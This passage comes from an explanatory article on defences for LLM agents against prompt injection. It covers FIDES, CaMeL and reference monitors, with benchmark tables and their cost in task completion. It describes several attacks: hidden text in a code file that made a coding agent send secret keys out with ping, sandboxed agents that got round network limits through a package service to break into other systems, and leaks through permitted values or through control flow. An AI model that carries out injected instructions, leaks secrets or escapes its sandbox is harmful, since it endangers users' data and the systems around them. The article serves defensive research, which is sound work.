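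Constrained decoding can limit the quarantined model's output to "true" or "false", so the planner receives only one bit about the page, which a developer may decide is safe enough to act on. This would work for the visitor who wants an email only if the library is open after five. However, someone who edits the page can still choose the bit by changing the listed hours. The protection also weakens with each additional question, since ten true-or-false answers can distinguish 1,024 cases.

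Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's four task suites. They left out constrained decoding because most of the tasks didn't need it. The "basic" agent in the table puts all tool results straight into the conversation. The middle columns show the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. The last column shows how many injections succeeded in a separate test, excluding cases the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored.

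| Agent | Policy checks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | off | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Basic | on | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES | off | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES | on | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

The policy checks stopped every injection, even for the basic agent. Hiding text in variables wasn't enough by itself, because the planner could still read them. The variables let the agent complete more tasks with the checks on, except in the travel suite, where GPT-4o often used them badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

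Its secrecy guarantee covers only data that the agent passes on directly. An outsider who sees which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the data that led to those calls. Costa and colleagues decided that blocking these indirect leaks would be too restrictive.

Indirect leaks are also easy to overlook. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found one in CaMeL, which tries to track them. In their example, a public variable `rich` starts as true, and the program resets it to false only if a secret bank balance is low. CaMeL updates labels only for steps that run, so when the balance is high and the program skips the reset, `rich` keeps its public label and an email can reveal its value. Garby and colleagues designed a language without this flaw and used the proof assistant Lean to prove that secrets can't affect public results in any program written in it.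 The proof doesn't cover what someone could learn from whether the program finishes.

### What the guarantees cost

*Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) reports that CaMeL originally completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The gap was larger when Garby and colleagues later reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models. CaMeL completed 37.5% of those tasks with its policies on and 67 to 71% with them off. *CapLite* (2026), a study of small models, found that CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks but used 93,700 tokens per task, more than three times as many as an undefended agent.

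On new test cases from *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL lowered attack success from 17.5% to 2.5% but completed 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, a defence without comparable guarantees, allowed 7.5% of the attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. For an agent that can do little harm, PromptArmor may well be the better choice.

The disadvantage of planning first depends on how often an agent has to look at untrusted data before it can choose its next step. Costa and colleagues found that this happens in 5% of the workspace tasks but 44% of the banking tasks. The benefit varies too. Garby and colleagues found that in about two thirds of the banking suite's combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the plan would never include, so a fixed plan was generally enough to stop it. In the other third, stopping the attack depended on the policies.

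### Attacks through permitted values

Someone who edits the library's page can still change four o'clock to nine. The agent, following its plan, then emails the wrong time to the intended recipient without breaking any rule about tools or recipients. Costa and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an email contains an instruction for the quarantined model to return an empty summary. A stricter policy could require every argument to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't email anything it had read on the page.

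Sometimes the user wants untrusted data to determine a sensitive action. One banking task, for example, asks the agent to read a bill from a file and pay it. Garby and colleagues allow this through endorsement, in which the planner declares in advance that a particular untrusted value may enter a protected call. Without endorsement, task completion fell from 75.0% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another, though the suite has only 16 tasks and the margins of error are wide.

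Their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks were on a task of this kind, in which the agent had to pay as a file instructed and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Without endorsement, the software blocks both the attack and the genuine payment. CaMeL failed on the same case, which its designers had excluded from the attacks it was meant to stop. The genuine request and the attacker's have the same source and form, so labels of origin can't distinguish them.

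### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a May 2026 position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, generalises the approach. It argues that an agent's designer shouldn't rely on the model to behave well, just as an operating system doesn't rely on its programs to behave well. A reference monitor, a piece of trusted code, should check every action the model requests against an explicit policy. The limits would then hold whether a bad request came from an injection, an ordinary mistake or a model with aims of its own.

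Checking every action is hard. In one of the paper's cases, text hidden in a code file made Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code read secret keys and send them out with `ping`, a network command it could run without human approval. In another, OpenAI ran agents in separate sandboxes with some safeguards switched off. The agents got around their network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages, then broke into systems at Hugging Face. The restrictions covered direct connections, but the package service could connect for them, much as a summary position can carry text past a mask.

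A monitor also needs an exact policy, and "Do not share sensitive data" isn't one, because what counts as sensitive depends on the situation. A developer could have another language model interpret the rule, but attackers could then target that model, and the rule would again have only a statistical meaning. The paper treats translating such rules into reliable formal policies as an open problem.

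The objection most relevant to role markers is that rigidly separating instructions from data blocks useful instructions that arrive in data, such as a tool's online documentation or a web page's steps for renewing a library card. The position paper accepts this and suggests exceptions through endorsement, human approval or signed documents. It notes that a signature establishes who wrote the text but doesn't show that the text is safe.

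A planner can also follow the rules of the separation and still defeat its purpose. When asked to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, CaMeL's planner wrote a small interpreter that matched each possible instruction in the file to one of the agent's tools. The plan was fixed in advance and came only from trusted text, but the file's contents determined the agent's actions. With the policies off, attacks succeeded in two of Garby and colleagues' runs.

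For the card renewal, software can limit what the page's steps can do by letting the agent submit the renewal form but blocking any email or payment. If someone has edited the page so that the steps renew the card under a different postal address, the software will still allow the form, so either the model or the visitor has to notice the wrong address.
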